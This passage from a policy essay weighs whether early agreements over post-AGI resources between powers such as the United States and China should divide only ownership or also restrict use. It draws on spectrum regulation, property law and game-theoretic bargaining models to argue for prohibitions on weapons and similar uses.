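A famous example in English law began in 1808, when Charles Tulk sold the garden in the middle of London's Leicester Square to a buyer who promised to keep it free of buildings. The land later passed to Edward Moxhay, who had not made that promise but knew about it and wanted to build. In *Tulk v Moxhay* (1848) the court stopped him, so one owner's promise became a limit on later owners. English courts have been less willing to hold later owners to promises that require them to do something. In *Rhone v Stephens* (1994) the House of Lords held that the new owner of a house did not have to keep an earlier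 owner's promise to repair the roof over the cottage next door.

The use restriction in Moorhouse's proposal applies no matter who owns the resource, which a personal promise cannot achieve. Resources divided before an intelligence explosion could have many successive owners, including buyers who did not exist when the parties signed. A treaty is more like a promise than a law because it binds only the states that join, although it normally outlives the governments that signed it. Conditions attached to title would be more durable. States have occasionally attached such conditions to territory, as in the 1920 treaty that recognised Norway's sovereignty over Svalbard, but among private owners they require a register of titles and a court that buyers cannot ignore.

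### What limits on use cost in radio

For most of the twentieth century, the American government decided both who could use each radio frequency and for what purpose. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) reserved bands for particular uses, such as AM radio, television or radio astronomy, and then held hearings to choose the licence holders, as *Beyond Coase* describes. Kwerel and Williams point out in *Moving toward a Market for Spectrum* that the holder of a television licence could not run a mobile phone service on the same frequencies, even if this would interfere with nobody.

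In 1943 the Supreme Court defended tight control of radio because only a limited number of stations can operate without interfering with one another. The economist Ronald Coase rejected this reasoning in *The Federal Communications Commission* (1959). Hazlett, Porter and Smith (2011) explain in *Radio Spectrum and the Disruptive Clarity of Ronald Coase* that the court and the regulators had confused the question of who should hold a frequency with that of how to use it. Coase argued that land and labour are scarce too, and people buy and sell them. Owners of neighbouring frequencies could pay each other to reduce interference, or tolerate it where the signals were worth more than the harm it caused. He thought "the aim should be to maximize output" rather than to minimise interference.

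The auctions that began in 1994 changed how the government chose licence holders, but did not in themselves let the holders choose how to use their frequencies. By the end of 2008 the FCC had sold 27,484 licences for $52.6 billion. Coase had warned that selling licences would be a limited reform while detailed operating rules stayed in place. Kwerel and Williams (2002), in *A Proposal for a Rapid Transition to Market Allocation of Spectrum*, calculated that only about 7% of the most valuable frequencies were fully licensed to exclusive holders who could choose their use. For much of the rest, American policy was the reverse of an ownership-only deal, because a company could buy a television station along with its licence but could not use the frequencies for phones.

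The estimated losses are large. In their earlier paper, Kwerel and Williams put the gain from letting a single Los Angeles television station switch to mobile phone service at more than $1 billion. They also cite an estimate that delay in starting mobile service cost the American economy more than $86 billion. These figures are uncertain, since a later estimate was $34 billion for each year of delay. Both estimates of delay concern the FCC's slowness to open any band to mobile phones, so they measure the cost of central planning more than the cost of restricting an existing owner. Hazlett and colleagues add that even after analogue television ended, about 83% of local channels carried no broadcast, because regulators used empty channels to keep stations apart. The R Street Institute, a think tank, calls the reservation of one band for education a waste of resources. All of these writers favour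 markets in spectrum, but it is hard to dispute that people later found much more valuable uses than the ones officials had chosen early on.

Reformers proposed keeping some limits. Older licences often specified the transmitter's location, power and type of signal. In their 2002 paper, Kwerel and Williams proposed replacing such rules about "inputs" with limits on "outputs", such as the power that may cross into a neighbour's area or frequencies. The holder could then replace one television mast with a hundred small phone transmitters, as long as the signal at the boundary stayed within the limit. American mobile licences already worked roughly this way, leaving the choice of technology, service and business model largely to the holder.

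Radio is an easy case for leaving use open, because interference stops when somebody switches off the transmitter. If regulators allow a harmful use of radio, they can correct most of the mistake later, but nobody can undo a war or restore an asteroid that its owner has used up.

### A case for ownership-only deals

Moorhouse does not argue for the ownership-only rule, but his wider worries about early decisions suggest an argument with four premises:

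1. People who decide early will judge poorly which uses of future resources are good.
2. Early commitments are hard to undo.
3. Dividing ownership captures most of the gains from sharing risk.
4. Owners can settle questions of use later without loss.

If all four are true, early deals should divide ownership and leave use alone.

The experience with radio supports the premise about poor judgement. The FCC had expert staff and was planning for a few decades of fairly familiar technology, yet it reserved valuable frequencies for the wrong uses. Governments planning how to use the Sun's energy would know much less. But people who don't know what a resource is good for will also struggle to decide how much of it to sell. Moorhouse himself worries about someone who trades away future resources because they see little use for them, then later thinks of many uses. Poor judgement is therefore a reason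 against early deals in general. It is a stronger reason against plans for use only because dividing shares can require less knowledge. A government may be sure that it prefers half of everything to a coin toss for all of it, without knowing what it would build.

Terms about ownership and terms about use are also both hard to undo, ownership perhaps more so. The people whom a promise about use protects can release the owner from it just by agreeing to, perhaps for a price. Taking back a hundred stars requires either persuading the owner to give them up or seizing them by force. Leaving a use open can be irreversible too, if an owner does something permanent before anyone objects. So the difficulty of undoing commitments favours leaving use open only where owners can reverse what they do.

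In Moorhouse's model of the United States and China, the premise about risk sharing is true by assumption, because the model ignores use. The result changes if the owners might fight. Let q be the chance that the two countries arm themselves and fight a war that leaves each with 1 unit, and assume, generously to the alternative, that racing for everything carries no such danger. With logarithmic utility, an even split is then worth the same to each country as a guaranteed

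5,000^(1 − q) units.

| Chance of war after the deal | What the even split is worth to each country | Share of the original gain that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5,000 units | 100% |
| 5% | 3,266 units | 65% |
| 10% | 2,133 units | 41% |
| 25% | 595 units | 10% |
| 46% | about 100 units | almost none |

The race for everything is worth 100 units, so the original gain is 4,900. The deal therefore beats the race unless the chance of war is nearly 50% or higher, which favours dividing ownership even with no limits on use. But dividing ownership captures "most" of the gain only while the chance of war stays below about 8%. At 10%, a ban that reliably prevented the war would be worth more to each country than the division alone. These figures have all the weaknesses of logarithmic utility, which treats a fall to 1 unit as a disaster but not as extinction.

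### The price of waiting to restrain an owner

The weakest of the four premises is that nothing is lost if owners decide later how their resources are used. It resembles Grossman and Hart's result that free and well-informed bargaining leads to efficient use whoever the owner is. Even if that result holds, an owner can still charge others in return for limiting how it uses the resource.

Suppose two people own 100 units each. Each has an even chance of being the one whose land turns out to suit a plant that would earn its owner 10 units and cost the neighbour 90. Before they know whose land it is, both would gladly accept a ban on the plant without payment. Once they know, the owner of the site will want to be paid not to build. Stopping the plant saves 80 units overall, and if they split that saving equally, the neighbour pays the owner 50.

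| What happens | Owner of the site | Neighbour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| They ban the plant early | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| The owner builds the plant | 110 | 10 | 120 |
| The neighbour pays for restraint | 150 | 50 | 200 |

The total after late bargaining is the same as after an early ban, but leaving the use open exposes each person to a coin toss between 150 and 50 units. To someone with logarithmic utility, that gamble is worth only about 87 guaranteed units, so each person loses the equivalent of about 13 units. A deal that covers only ownership therefore reintroduces the kind of risk that early deals are supposed to remove.

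The importance of a dispute depends on how large the harm is relative to what each person owns. If both people owned 5,000 units, the same payment of 50 would be trivial, and the uncertainty would be as bad for each of them as losing about a quarter of a unit. Owners who become very rich could therefore leave most minor disputes until later. The uses worth settling early are those over which an owner could lose a large part of their share.

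Late bargaining can also fail to stop the harm. If the villagers threatened by the plant could raise only 5 units between them, they could not match the 10 that the owner stood to earn, and the owner would build the plant even though it would destroy far more than it produced. The prospect of payment also gives people a reason to acquire the power to harm. In the example, owning the site is worth an extra 50 units even if nobody builds the plant, so people might spend up to that much to acquire it. Grossman and Hart are concerned with useful investments that people fail to make because someone else will capture the gain, whereas here the expected bargain encourages people to make a wasteful investment.

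Changes in power make these problems worse. Moorhouse observes that once countries know their positions after an intelligence explosion, any agreement will depend more on what each could do without an agreement. He raises a similar problem for deals that expire and have to be renegotiated. The stronger party will get better terms, and both may race to strengthen their positions before the deal expires, so that it breaks down. A deal that settles only ownership has the same problem when the parties later negotiate use, and it doesn't even set a date for them to do so. If one country had a decisive strategic advantage by then, it would not need to negotiate at all.

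In radio, the government could limit what owners charged. When the FCC opened several bands to new services in 1992, it let most existing users stay for two years. After that, a newcomer could make them move by paying the full cost of the move. Kwerel and Williams explain that this stopped a single user from blocking a service across a large area or demanding an exorbitant price. The rule exempted public safety services such as the police.

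The process can still be slow. American spectrum auctions resumed in 2026 after years without one, and the first sale raised more than $3.5 billion (Law360, *FCC Spectrum Auction Pulls In More Than $3.5B*). *Spectrum supercycle* (Blackman, 2026) reports plans for more in 2027 and 2028. One of these covers frequencies that satellite operators now use. The winners must help pay for the operators to move, and the auction will help pay to replace aircraft altimeters that the new signals might disturb (Brome, 2026, *FCC Announces Upper C-Band Spectrum Auction*). New services could begin in December 2030 at the earliest, four and a half years after the announcement, even though a regulator is in charge and few people are opposed in principle. If a decade brings a century's worth of technological progress, owners could do a lot of damage in that time.

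### How the two proposals conflict between great powers

Within a country, the use restriction and the ownership-only rule are easy to combine. A parliament can ban private arsenals, and Annie and Bob can trade shares of the Sun's energy without mentioning weapons. The ban applies to them and to anyone who buys from them, and a later parliament can amend it.

Moorhouse stresses that the United States and China cannot appeal to a more powerful body to enforce an agreement. Each could ban weapons in its own domestic law, but that would restrain its citizens and companies rather than the state, which could repeal the law at any time. The two governments can therefore be bound only by a ban they agree to themselves, but such a ban is an agreement about use, which a strict ownership-only rule keeps out of the deal.

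The governments could instead sign two treaties, one to divide the resources and one to ban the weapons. If each government would sign the first only because the other was signing the second, the two treaties would be a single bargain, and the ownership-only rule would have changed only how that bargain was written down. If they signed the arms treaty years later, the rule would have done harm, because the stronger country could by then demand concessions in return for its restraint. One practical advantage of separate treaties is that the parties can revise the ban without reopening the question of who owns what.

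An alternative in Moorhouse's paper is to build the missing authority. The two countries could jointly create an impartial military, controlled by AI systems bound to enforce the deal. It might also enforce a ban on weapons. But to create it, the countries would have to make quite large commitments about how they use their resources, since they would have to agree to spend some of them on this military and to give it more force than either country could resist.

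The division of ownership may itself depend on limits on use. Moorhouse's simplest suggestion for keeping a great-power deal stable is for both countries to grow in proportion and maintain a balance of forces, so that neither can gain a decisive advantage. He notes that the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited even defensive weapons, to keep both sides vulnerable. A country that promises not to build certain defences, or not to grow faster than its rival, has accepted a limit on how it uses its own property. A strict ownership-only rule would therefore prevent the two governments from agreeing to the conduct that would make their division last.

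His paper does not seem to be meant so strictly. One of its suggestions for a modest first deal is to cover only "the use of resources likely to be useful within (say) 20 years". The appendix also mentions that the countries could spend part of the surplus from their deal on moral public goods, which would be a positive plan. The sentence that confines deals to ownership is better read as a safeguard for some deals than as a definition of all of them.

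### Prohibitions without plans

Much of the conflict disappears if an early deal may include a few prohibitions but no plans for how to use the resources. The United States and China could then divide resources and ban weapons in one treaty.

There are good reasons to treat prohibitions differently from positive commitments. People can be confident that engineered plagues are a bad use of resources long before they know the best use. An owner can obey any number of prohibitions at once, whereas positive commitments compete for the same resources. The English cases about the garden and the roof suggest that a prohibition is also easier to pass on to a buyer, because the buyer can comply by doing nothing.

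A prohibition can amount to a plan. The rule that a television station must broadcast television also bans any other use of its frequencies, and this is the kind of ban that proved so expensive. A treaty that forbade every use of an asteroid except farming would contain only prohibitions, yet it would completely settle how the asteroid is used. A rule should be judged by how much freedom it leaves and whom it protects. A limit on the signal that crosses a neighbour's boundary leaves the licence holder thousands of options and protects someone else. A ban on weapons that could destroy another country's settlements does the same, whereas the farming rule allows only one use and protects no one else.

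Bans also need some positive duties to work. A country that promises not to build a weapon may have to report what it is building and let inspectors in, using its own sites and staff. The exception for prohibitions would have to cover these duties too, or no one could verify that the country was complying.

Excluding positive plans does the most harm where many owners want a shared good, because prohibitions do little to produce one. An early deal could help by setting a procedure instead of a plan. For example, the million galaxy owners could agree that a later vote would fix how much each must contribute. They would still leave the choice of project to wiser people, but nobody could opt out of the vote after learning how rich they were. It is debatable whether such a clause is about ownership or use. In Grossman and Hart's terms, it moves some residual control from individual owners to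 the voters.

Mistaken prohibitions are a danger too. Two countries can easily lift a ban that both come to regret, but if only one regrets it, the other can demand something in return for its consent. With many parties, any one of them might withhold consent. A review date helps with this, and the 1959 Antarctic Treaty allowed for one after 30 years, but it may also set off the race for bargaining power that Moorhouse fears. The safest uses to ban early are therefore those that would be disastrous for someone else and that few people could imagine wanting to permit later. Bans that rest only on moral disapproval are riskier. They could lock in early moral errors and prevent moral trade, in which people with different values each change their conduct so that both think the result better.

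### Resources that nobody can own or trade

Everything so far assumes that future resources will have owners who can sell them, but Moorhouse also considers futures without such owners. The law might allow people to own stars but forbid them to transfer ownership. Or stars might not be property at all, and instead be administered for everyone by a public agency or through some form of AI-assisted collective decision-making.

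Owners who cannot transfer their titles still have residual control, and they can bargain over how they exercise it. In the earlier example, Ben sold Ava the 50 units he would hold if totalism turned out to be right. If the law forbade the sale, he could keep the title and promise to use those units as she directed, and she could promise to use 6 of hers as he directed in the opposite case. This bargain would give Ava the same expected moral impact as the sale. An ownership-only rule would forbid the bargain, but it would allow a sale with nearly identical effects if people could trade titles.

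Where a public body administers the resources, the only thing people can trade is their influence over its decisions. Most democracies forbid people to sell their votes, since political influence is not supposed to depend on wealth, and Moorhouse expects similar rules to cover future votes about stars. But American voters in different states can effectively swap votes by agreeing to support each other's candidates, and legislators routinely support each other's bills. An early deal could make such a swap depend on the answer to an open question. For example, Ben could agree to vote with Ava on how to use the stars if totalism proved right, and she could agree to vote with him if it did not. Moorhouse knows of no precedent for a conditional swap but guesses that the law would allow it. People could also agree on how to spend money on political campaigns.

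These deals would do little for someone who only wanted to be richer, since nobody would gain any property, but they could still help people who care about what happens to the resources. Every one of them is an agreement about use, so a rule that strictly limited early deals to ownership would forbid them all. A cap on how much of their future influence people may commit would fit this case better, because it would limit rash deals while still allowing others.

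Great powers could deliberately choose joint control. Suppose the United States and China owned the asteroids together and neither could use them without the other's consent. Even if their deal mentioned only ownership, neither country could build weapons from the asteroids unless the other agreed. Sharing residual control would therefore restrict use without a list of forbidden uses. But each country could also block good uses or demand payment for its consent.

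## Weapons built with resources from a deal

Joint ownership would stop either country from building weapons alone, but most early deals would give each country its own share without restricting how it is used. Weapons are the most serious problem for such deals because a country can use them to take the other's share. China would still have its 5,000 units if the United States used its own 5,000 to build monuments, but it could lose everything if the United States attacked with an army built with resources from the deal.

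In *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?*, Moorhouse gives no argument for banning weapons. Political scientists have studied a very similar problem, in which states bargain over things, such as territory, that make whoever gets them stronger in later bargaining. Their models help show when a ban on weapons would matter, though they were not designed for early deals.

### Losing a share slice by slice

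In *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, Fearon (1996) models two states that repeatedly divide a territory. In each round, one state (the proposer) proposes a division, and the other (the responder) accepts it or goes to war. Both states suffer losses in a war, and the winner takes all the territory permanently. Each state's chance of winning depends on how much territory it held in the previous round, so a responder that gives up land in one round is less likely to win a war in the next.

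Fearon proves that the responder never fights early, while it still can, as long as neither state enjoys risk, they can divide the territory as finely as they like, and small changes in territory only slightly change the odds of victory. The proposer takes one piece of territory too small to be worth a war, then another, a strategy known as salami tactics.

In the simplest version, a state's chance of winning equals its share of the territory, and each slice is

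c(1 − δ)²

of the whole. Here c is the responder's cost of war, on a scale where holding all the territory for one round is worth 1, and δ is how much the responder values the next round relative to this one. If c is 1 and δ is 0.9, the proposer takes 1% of the territory in each round. A responder that starts with half will have nothing after 50 rounds, and no war will have taken place.

If territory has no effect on military strength, the odds stay even, and the proposer can demand c(1 − δ), which is 10% of the territory, only once. The responder's share drops to 40% and stays there. Its first-round loss is ten times as large as when territory affects strength, but it ends up far better off.

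Fearon also considers cases in between, where the proposer's chance of winning is ½(1 − b) + b × (its share), and b measures how strongly resources affect the odds. The table shows the results of his formulas for the same values of c and δ, starting from an even split.

| Effect of resources on the odds of victory | What happens to the responder's half |
|---|---|
| None | Falls to 40% at once and stays there |
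| Weak (b = 0.5) | Shrinks gradually towards 30% |
| Proportional (b = 1) | Disappears after 50 rounds |
| Strong (b = 2) | Disappears after 26 rounds |

This is a good argument for restricting the use of resources to build weapons. An effective ban on turning resources into military strength would move owners to the top row, where each permanently keeps a large share. It would not make the outcome fair, because the proposer would still profit from making all the offers.

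The exact figures depend on the assumptions. If war cost a fifth as much, the responder would keep 48% in the top row and 46% in the next. From an even start, the results in the bottom two rows also depend on who makes the offers. But Fearon shows that when resources strongly affect the odds and one state starts out clearly ahead, peaceful bargaining completely or almost completely eliminates the smaller state under almost any procedure, as long as the division keeps moving in one direction. An early deal could fail in the same way, through many small encroachments, none of which seemed worth a war.

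### When power shifts too fast

Salami tactics keep the peace only while each gain makes a small difference. Some gains, such as a mountain pass, a river crossing or a first nuclear weapon, make a large difference. The state that would have to concede one may prefer to fight while it still has a good chance of winning.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows that the same mechanism is behind several apparently different causes of war. A state that is about to become stronger would like to buy off its rival by promising to be generous later, but both sides know it will have no reason to keep that promise once it is strong. If power is going to shift by more than the two sides would save by avoiding war, the declining rival attacks first.

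When states are very patient and value every unit equally, and war permanently destroys a fraction d of everything, the declining state attacks if the rising state's chance of victory is about to increase by more than d/(1 − d). For example, if war would destroy 20%, the threshold is 25 percentage points. If the odds are even today, fighting now is worth half of the remaining 80% to the declining state, or 40% of the original total.

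If it waits until its rival has an 80% chance of winning, the rival can demand 64% and leave it with 36%, so it attacks instead of waiting. If the rival's chance were going to rise only to 70%, waiting would leave it with 44%, and it would keep the peace.

An intelligence explosion could easily cause a shift of that size, since a country with a small technological lead might go from even odds of winning a war to near certainty within months. A deal that divided resources but left weapons unrestricted would do little to reassure the country falling behind. By the same formula, if war would destroy half of everything, the threshold reaches 100 percentage points, so no shift in power is large enough to make attacking worthwhile.

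Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, asks why the rising state would not give up some of its future strength. In his two-round model, two states with no secrets from each other can also bargain over military capabilities, and war never occurs, however fast power would otherwise have shifted. In the example above, the rising state could limit its forces so that its chance of victory rose only to 70%. This is more credible than promising to be generous, because the rising state would not have the strength to go back on the bargain later. Chadefaux gives the example of the French minister Choiseul, who rebuilt the navy in the eighteenth century but held it to two-thirds the size of Britain's to avoid provoking an attack.

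A ban on arming would apply this idea to an early deal. A country might then accept a division it would otherwise refuse, because it would no longer have to fear that its rival would use the other half to build weapons.

### A constructed example: 5,000 units each

Suppose two countries have split 10,000 units evenly, and either can spend 2,000 of its 5,000 on weapons. If only one arms, it attacks and wins with 97% probability. The winner gets the remaining 8,000 units and the loser gets 1. If both arm, they deter each other and keep 3,000 each. As in Moorhouse's original example, each government has logarithmic utility. All the numbers are invented to show the logic.

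| Situation | What a country ends up with | Utility | Equivalent guaranteed amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither arms | 5,000 | 3.70 | 5,000 |
| It arms alone | 8,000 with a 97% chance, otherwise 1 | 3.79 | 6,109 |
| Only its rival arms | 8,000 with a 3% chance, otherwise 1 | 0.12 | 1.3 |
| Both arm | 3,000 | 3.48 | 3,000 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both arm, and each loses 40% of its share to buy weapons that neither uses.

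Whether a ban is needed depends heavily on the technology. For a government with logarithmic utility, which regards a fall to 1 unit as a disaster, arming alone is worthwhile only if the attack has a better than 94.8% chance of success. A government that valued every unit equally would arm at any chance above 62.5%. Moorhouse's case for sharing relies on governments being cautious, and that caution also makes them less likely to attack each other afterwards.

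Caution can also cause an arms race that neither side wants. Once a country has built its weapons, it compares attacking with keeping the 3,000 units it has left, rather than the original 5,000. With logarithmic utility, it will attack if its chance of success is above 89.1%. Between 89.1% and 94.8%, neither country wants to arm if it is sure the other will not, but each will arm if it strongly suspects the other will. Reassurance could be enough to prevent a race in that range. Below 89.1%, even an armed country would leave an unarmed neighbour alone, so neither needs a ban. Governments that valued every unit equally would have no such middle range, and would stop arming below 62.5%.

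In this example, the danger of a new weapon depends mainly on how likely it is to succeed, and less on how many resources it takes to build. If arming took 200 units instead of 2,000, the chance of success needed to make it worthwhile would fall only from 94.8% to 92.7%. An arms race would also waste less, 4% of each share instead of 40%.

### Deals that only a ban makes possible

When the odds are even, the arms race wastes a lot but does not ruin the deal, because 3,000 guaranteed units are still much better than gambling for everything, which is worth only 100 units. The arms race can ruin the deal when one country is the favourite. If the United States had a 90% chance of winning outright, it would refuse anything below 3,981 units. It would accept 5,000 units protected by a ban, but not 5,000 units that an arms race would cut to 3,000.

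A larger American share could make that deal work. At a 95% chance, however, no division would work without a ban, because the United States would demand 6,310 units and only 6,000 would be left after both countries armed. With a ban, they would have the full 10,000 to divide, and China would accept less than 2 units.

The weaker country may have a stronger reason to refuse. If the odds were equal but China expected only the United States to arm in time, an even split would be worth 1.3 units to China. China would do better to reject the deal and race for everything.

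These comparisons assume that both countries obey the ban. In the example, neither would cheat if a cheater had at least a 28% chance of being caught early enough for its rival to arm too. For governments that valued every unit equally, the threshold would be 58%.

The example also treats arming as a single payment, whereas real countries have to maintain and replace their forces. Powell uses another model to show that the cost of doing this forever can cause a war, because the winner would no longer have to pay for deterrence. If states are very patient and value every unit of resources equally, at least one of them will prefer war whenever fighting would destroy a smaller share of their resources than they spend on deterring each other. Two such states that had to keep spending 40% of their resources on arms would be in danger of war if fighting would destroy less than 40%. President Eisenhower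 worried about this in 1953, when he wrote that the cost of staying ahead of the Soviet Union might "either drive us to war—or into some form of dictatorial government".

### The security dilemma

Two countries can end up in an arms race even if neither wants to attack. Jervis (1978) explains in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* that much of what a state does to make itself safer makes other states less safe. A householder who puts bars on the windows worries only burglars, but when Britain built a navy to protect its trade, it could also blockade other countries and seize their colonies.

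Objects other than weapons can also be threatening. Jervis quotes a 1903 British army memorandum about building a railway towards the Persian-Afghan border. Its author compared what would happen if only Britain built one, if only Russia did, and if both did. He concluded that Britain should build, because a Russian railway alone would be much worse than two railways, which would cancel each other out at some expense. He never mentioned the possibility that neither would build.

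Jervis argues that the fear of being exploited drives the dilemma more than anything else. A country that could survive being cheated can wait to see what its rival does, but one that a single blow could destroy has to react to the first ambiguous sign. In the constructed example, being cheated reduces the value of a country's share from 5,000 units to 1.3, so the country cannot safely wait.

One remedy would be for each country to keep some resources where no enemy could reach them. If the loser of a war always kept 1,000 units, the unarmed country's position would be worth about 1,060 units instead of 1.3. But an attacker would also lose less if its attack failed, so arming alone would become worthwhile at an 83% chance of success, down from 94.8%. Jervis sees the same danger among real states, and thinks the best case is a country that can survive being cheated but would still lose a lot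 if cooperation broke down.

### Whether attack or defence has the advantage

The dilemma is mildest when defence is easier than attack, because a country can then protect itself without frightening its neighbours much. Jervis separates two aspects of this balance. One is whether a country must spend more or less than a dollar on defence to offset each dollar its rival spends on attack, which mostly affects arms races. The other is whether a country, with the forces it already has, does better to strike first or to absorb an attack, which mostly affects how dangerous a crisis becomes.

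Governments often misjudge whether weapons favour attack or defence. Prussia's quick victories under Bismarck persuaded many Europeans that the next war would also favour the attacker, so they kept large armies and recruited allies in advance. But the First World War favoured defence. An early deal would require the parties to make this judgement about weapons that nobody has built.

Moorhouse says that whether great powers could keep a deal stable by growing in step depends partly on this balance between attack and defence. They would also need to see each other's capabilities, and he worries that one of them might easily amass the crucial technologies in secret. He doesn't estimate whether attack or defence would have the advantage in space, but some basic physics helps answer that question.

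Close to Earth, attackers have an advantage because satellites are fragile and follow predictable paths. The United States, Russia, China and India have all destroyed satellites of their own in tests.

Destroying things may be easy over interstellar distances too. An object moving at 10% of the speed of light carries about as much energy per kilogram as 108,000 tonnes of TNT, roughly seven times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Faster objects also leave less time for warning. If an attacker four light years away launched something at half the speed of light, the target could see the launch four years before impact. At 99% of the speed of light, it would have about 15 days. Both figures assume that someone was watching and that the launch was visible.

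Conquest looks much harder than destruction. Invaders would have to spend energy slowing down, then fight defenders who had the resources of an entire star system, using only what they had carried across interstellar space. An attacker might therefore be able to ruin a settlement but not capture it. The victim's other settlements, possibly many light years apart, would still be free to retaliate.

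If this is right, an attack for profit would rarely succeed against a widely scattered civilisation, and a ban would matter less than in the constructed example. The danger would be greatest early on, while most of both countries' people and industry were still in one solar system and a single surprise attack might disarm a rival. Later, the main threat might come from an owner who wanted to destroy others and did not care about keeping their resources.

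### Defences that make attack safer

Banning weapons of attack while allowing defences can go wrong, though it would be a natural compromise. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 shows why. It limited the United States and the Soviet Union to two missile-defence sites each, and a 1974 protocol cut this to one. The United States withdrew in 2002.

Suppose each side has 1,000 nuclear missiles and one side builds a shield that can stop 100. The shield would be almost useless against a full attack. But if its owner struck first and destroyed 900 of its rival's missiles on the ground, the shield could stop all 100 that were left. The owner could therefore attack without fear of retaliation, which would give its rival a reason to strike before the shield was ready.

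Moorhouse concludes from the treaty that each party may want to leave the other a way to disable its capabilities. A country would then need a much larger lead before breaking the deal became attractive. He mentions one version of this idea, "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which rival powers deter each other from seeking dominance by threatening to sabotage each other's AI projects.

Other defences are less worrying. A fortress that protects a town from invasion does not help its owner invade anyone else, and it makes the town less tempting to conquer. A rule for early deals would have to distinguish defences that prevent conquest from those that protect an attacker from retaliation, and some systems could do both. For example, a shield built around a star system to stop stray debris might later protect its owner from any retaliation.

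### Industry and research

A ban on finished weapons may achieve little if countries can quickly turn ordinary industry into weapons. Engines that could send cargo to another star at 10% of the speed of light could also send a projectile, and equipment that pushes asteroids away from the Earth could also push them towards it. In Fearon's model, states don't build weapons, and territory determines the odds of victory.

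Chadefaux's peaceful result also weakens when the things people enjoy also make a country strong. To reassure its rival, the rising state would then have to give up wealth as well as weapons. Chadefaux suggests that China might be unwilling to slow its economic growth just to reassure its neighbours. In this version of his model, bargaining can fail if one state cares less about the future than the other, because that state will not make a large sacrifice now for later peace.

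Shared control is one answer to this problem. In 1951, France, West Germany and four other countries placed their coal and steel industries under a common authority, which could monitor them and impose fines. Chadefaux points out that this let West Germany's economy grow while making it hard for the country to rearm unnoticed. Two great powers could do something similar with only the few industries that mattered most for weapons, such as production of the largest launch systems. This is easier if the weapons depend on something scarce, because if any advanced factory could build them, shared control would have to cover almost the whole economy.

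Even a perfect ban on weapons would not stop one country from outgrowing the other. A country with 100 times its rival's industry would not need a stockpile, because it could build one faster than its rival could respond. Preventing this would require limiting growth, which would mean a much greater sacrifice than limiting weapons.

Research is even harder to restrict, because people cannot give knowledge back. Chadefaux counts knowledge, training and experience among the capabilities that states cannot transfer. But he argues that these mostly multiply the effect of material forces, so a country with better knowledge could accept a lower limit on ships or missiles. This works while a weapon needs a lot of material, but it would fail if one discovery let a small laboratory make a decisive weapon. The parties would then have to restrict the research itself, including work with peaceful uses.

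### Weaker countries and outsiders

A country with a small share may need weapons to enforce the deal. Under a total ban, its safety would depend on its rival's honesty, because it could do nothing about a breach until it had rearmed. It might reasonably ask to keep enough weapons to deter an attack.

In the constructed example, a modest force on each side can work better than none. Suppose each country may spend 500 units on guards, and these guards reduce a fully armed attacker's chance of success from 97% to 85%. Each country then keeps 4,500 units. If one of them broke the limit and armed fully, attacking would leave it with an expected value of only about 1,970 units, compared with the 3,000 it would have if it didn't attack. So neither has a reason to break the limit. Each country spends a tenth of its share on guards instead of two-fifths on arming fully, and the arrangement relies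 much less on catching cheaters.

*Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (Fearon 2018) reaches a related conclusion with a model in which states choose how much to arm and whether to attack. They can cooperate by limiting their arms, but only as far as what Fearon calls a "war constraint" allows. In the model, arms also influence how states settle their other disputes, so a country that gave up its weapons might get worse terms in those disputes even if nobody attacked it.

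Chadefaux shows that a state may refuse to disarm towards one neighbour because it would then be weaker against another. If the United States and China gave up their most powerful weapons, both would be more exposed to any third power that had not signed. They could invite others to join or keep enough force to deter the strongest outsider, but each could also use that force against the other.

### Does a ban favour whoever can rearm fastest?

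If no country has weapons, the first to rebuild them could overpower the others. A ban might therefore shift military competition from armies to industry, giving the biggest advantage to the country that could convert its factories to weapons production soonest.

In the constructed example, the slower country gets 5,000 units if the ban holds, 3,000 if both countries arm openly, and the equivalent of 1.3 if its rival secretly breaks the ban and attacks. If the slower country has logarithmic utility, it should prefer an open arms race to the ban when it thinks the chance of such an attack is above about 6%. A government that valued every unit equally would tolerate a chance of up to 42%. Cautious governments gain a great deal from sharing resources, but they also have the most reason to fear that a ban might fail.

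Where the weapons allow it, the best protection against a rival rearming is for each party to keep limited forces, since the rival would then still face some resistance. The parties could also try to equalise the time each needs to rearm, for example by letting the slower country keep more spare parts or production lines. That would be difficult to negotiate, and new technology could quickly make the times unequal again.

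The objection also tends to rely on comparing the ban with a stable balance of armed countries, which may not be available. A country that could rearm faster under a ban could probably arm faster without one. If the slower country would lose an open race, its alternative to the ban is close to 1.3 units rather than 3,000, so even an unreliable ban would be an improvement. The objection is therefore strongest where two countries already have forces that deter each other and would have to dismantle them. It is much weaker for weapons that neither side has built yet, provided that the countries agree on the ban before either is confident of building them first.

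## Uses that other people regard as seriously wrong

Besides weapons, *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* suggests restricting any use that causes "what others view as major harms or wrongs". This would cover torturing digital minds (conscious beings that run on computers, if such beings are possible) and worshipping a god that the owner's neighbours consider false.

A ban on uses that other people regard as seriously wrong could, if read literally, forbid almost everything. *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) lists what various moral views see as catastrophes in today's world. Most religions see one in the fact that most people follow the wrong faith or none, and socialists see one in capitalism. People would also disagree about how to use space. Some environmentalists, and some people who care above all about suffering, would want to keep most of the universe as an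 empty nature reserve, while others would consider that a waste of nearly everything the universe could contain. If one group's serious objection were enough to ban a use, the owner of a star would not be allowed to settle it or to leave it alone.

### Three grounds for a ban

People who call a use seriously wrong may mean that it has victims, that it endangers other parties, or just that they object to it.

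| Ground for a ban | Clear case | Hard case |
|---|---|---|
| The use has victims | Torturing animals | Digital servants who never complain |
| It endangers other parties | Breeding a lethal virus | Creating millions of loyal new voters |
| Other people object | Worshipping an unpopular god | Filling a galaxy with minds that feel only bliss |

An owner might fill a star system with digital servants designed never to complain. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by MacAskill and Moorhouse, points out that mistreated groups have won much of their protection by protesting and organising. Chickens can't do that, and designers could make sure that digital servants never wanted to, so the servants' silence is very weak evidence that nothing is wrong. If they suffer despite what they say, they are victims, and a ban is easy to justify. If they really enjoy their lives, the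 harm is much harder to identify. MacAskill notes that owning a being with moral status might still be wrong, and that shutting one down might count as a death, but people who agree on all the facts could disagree about both.

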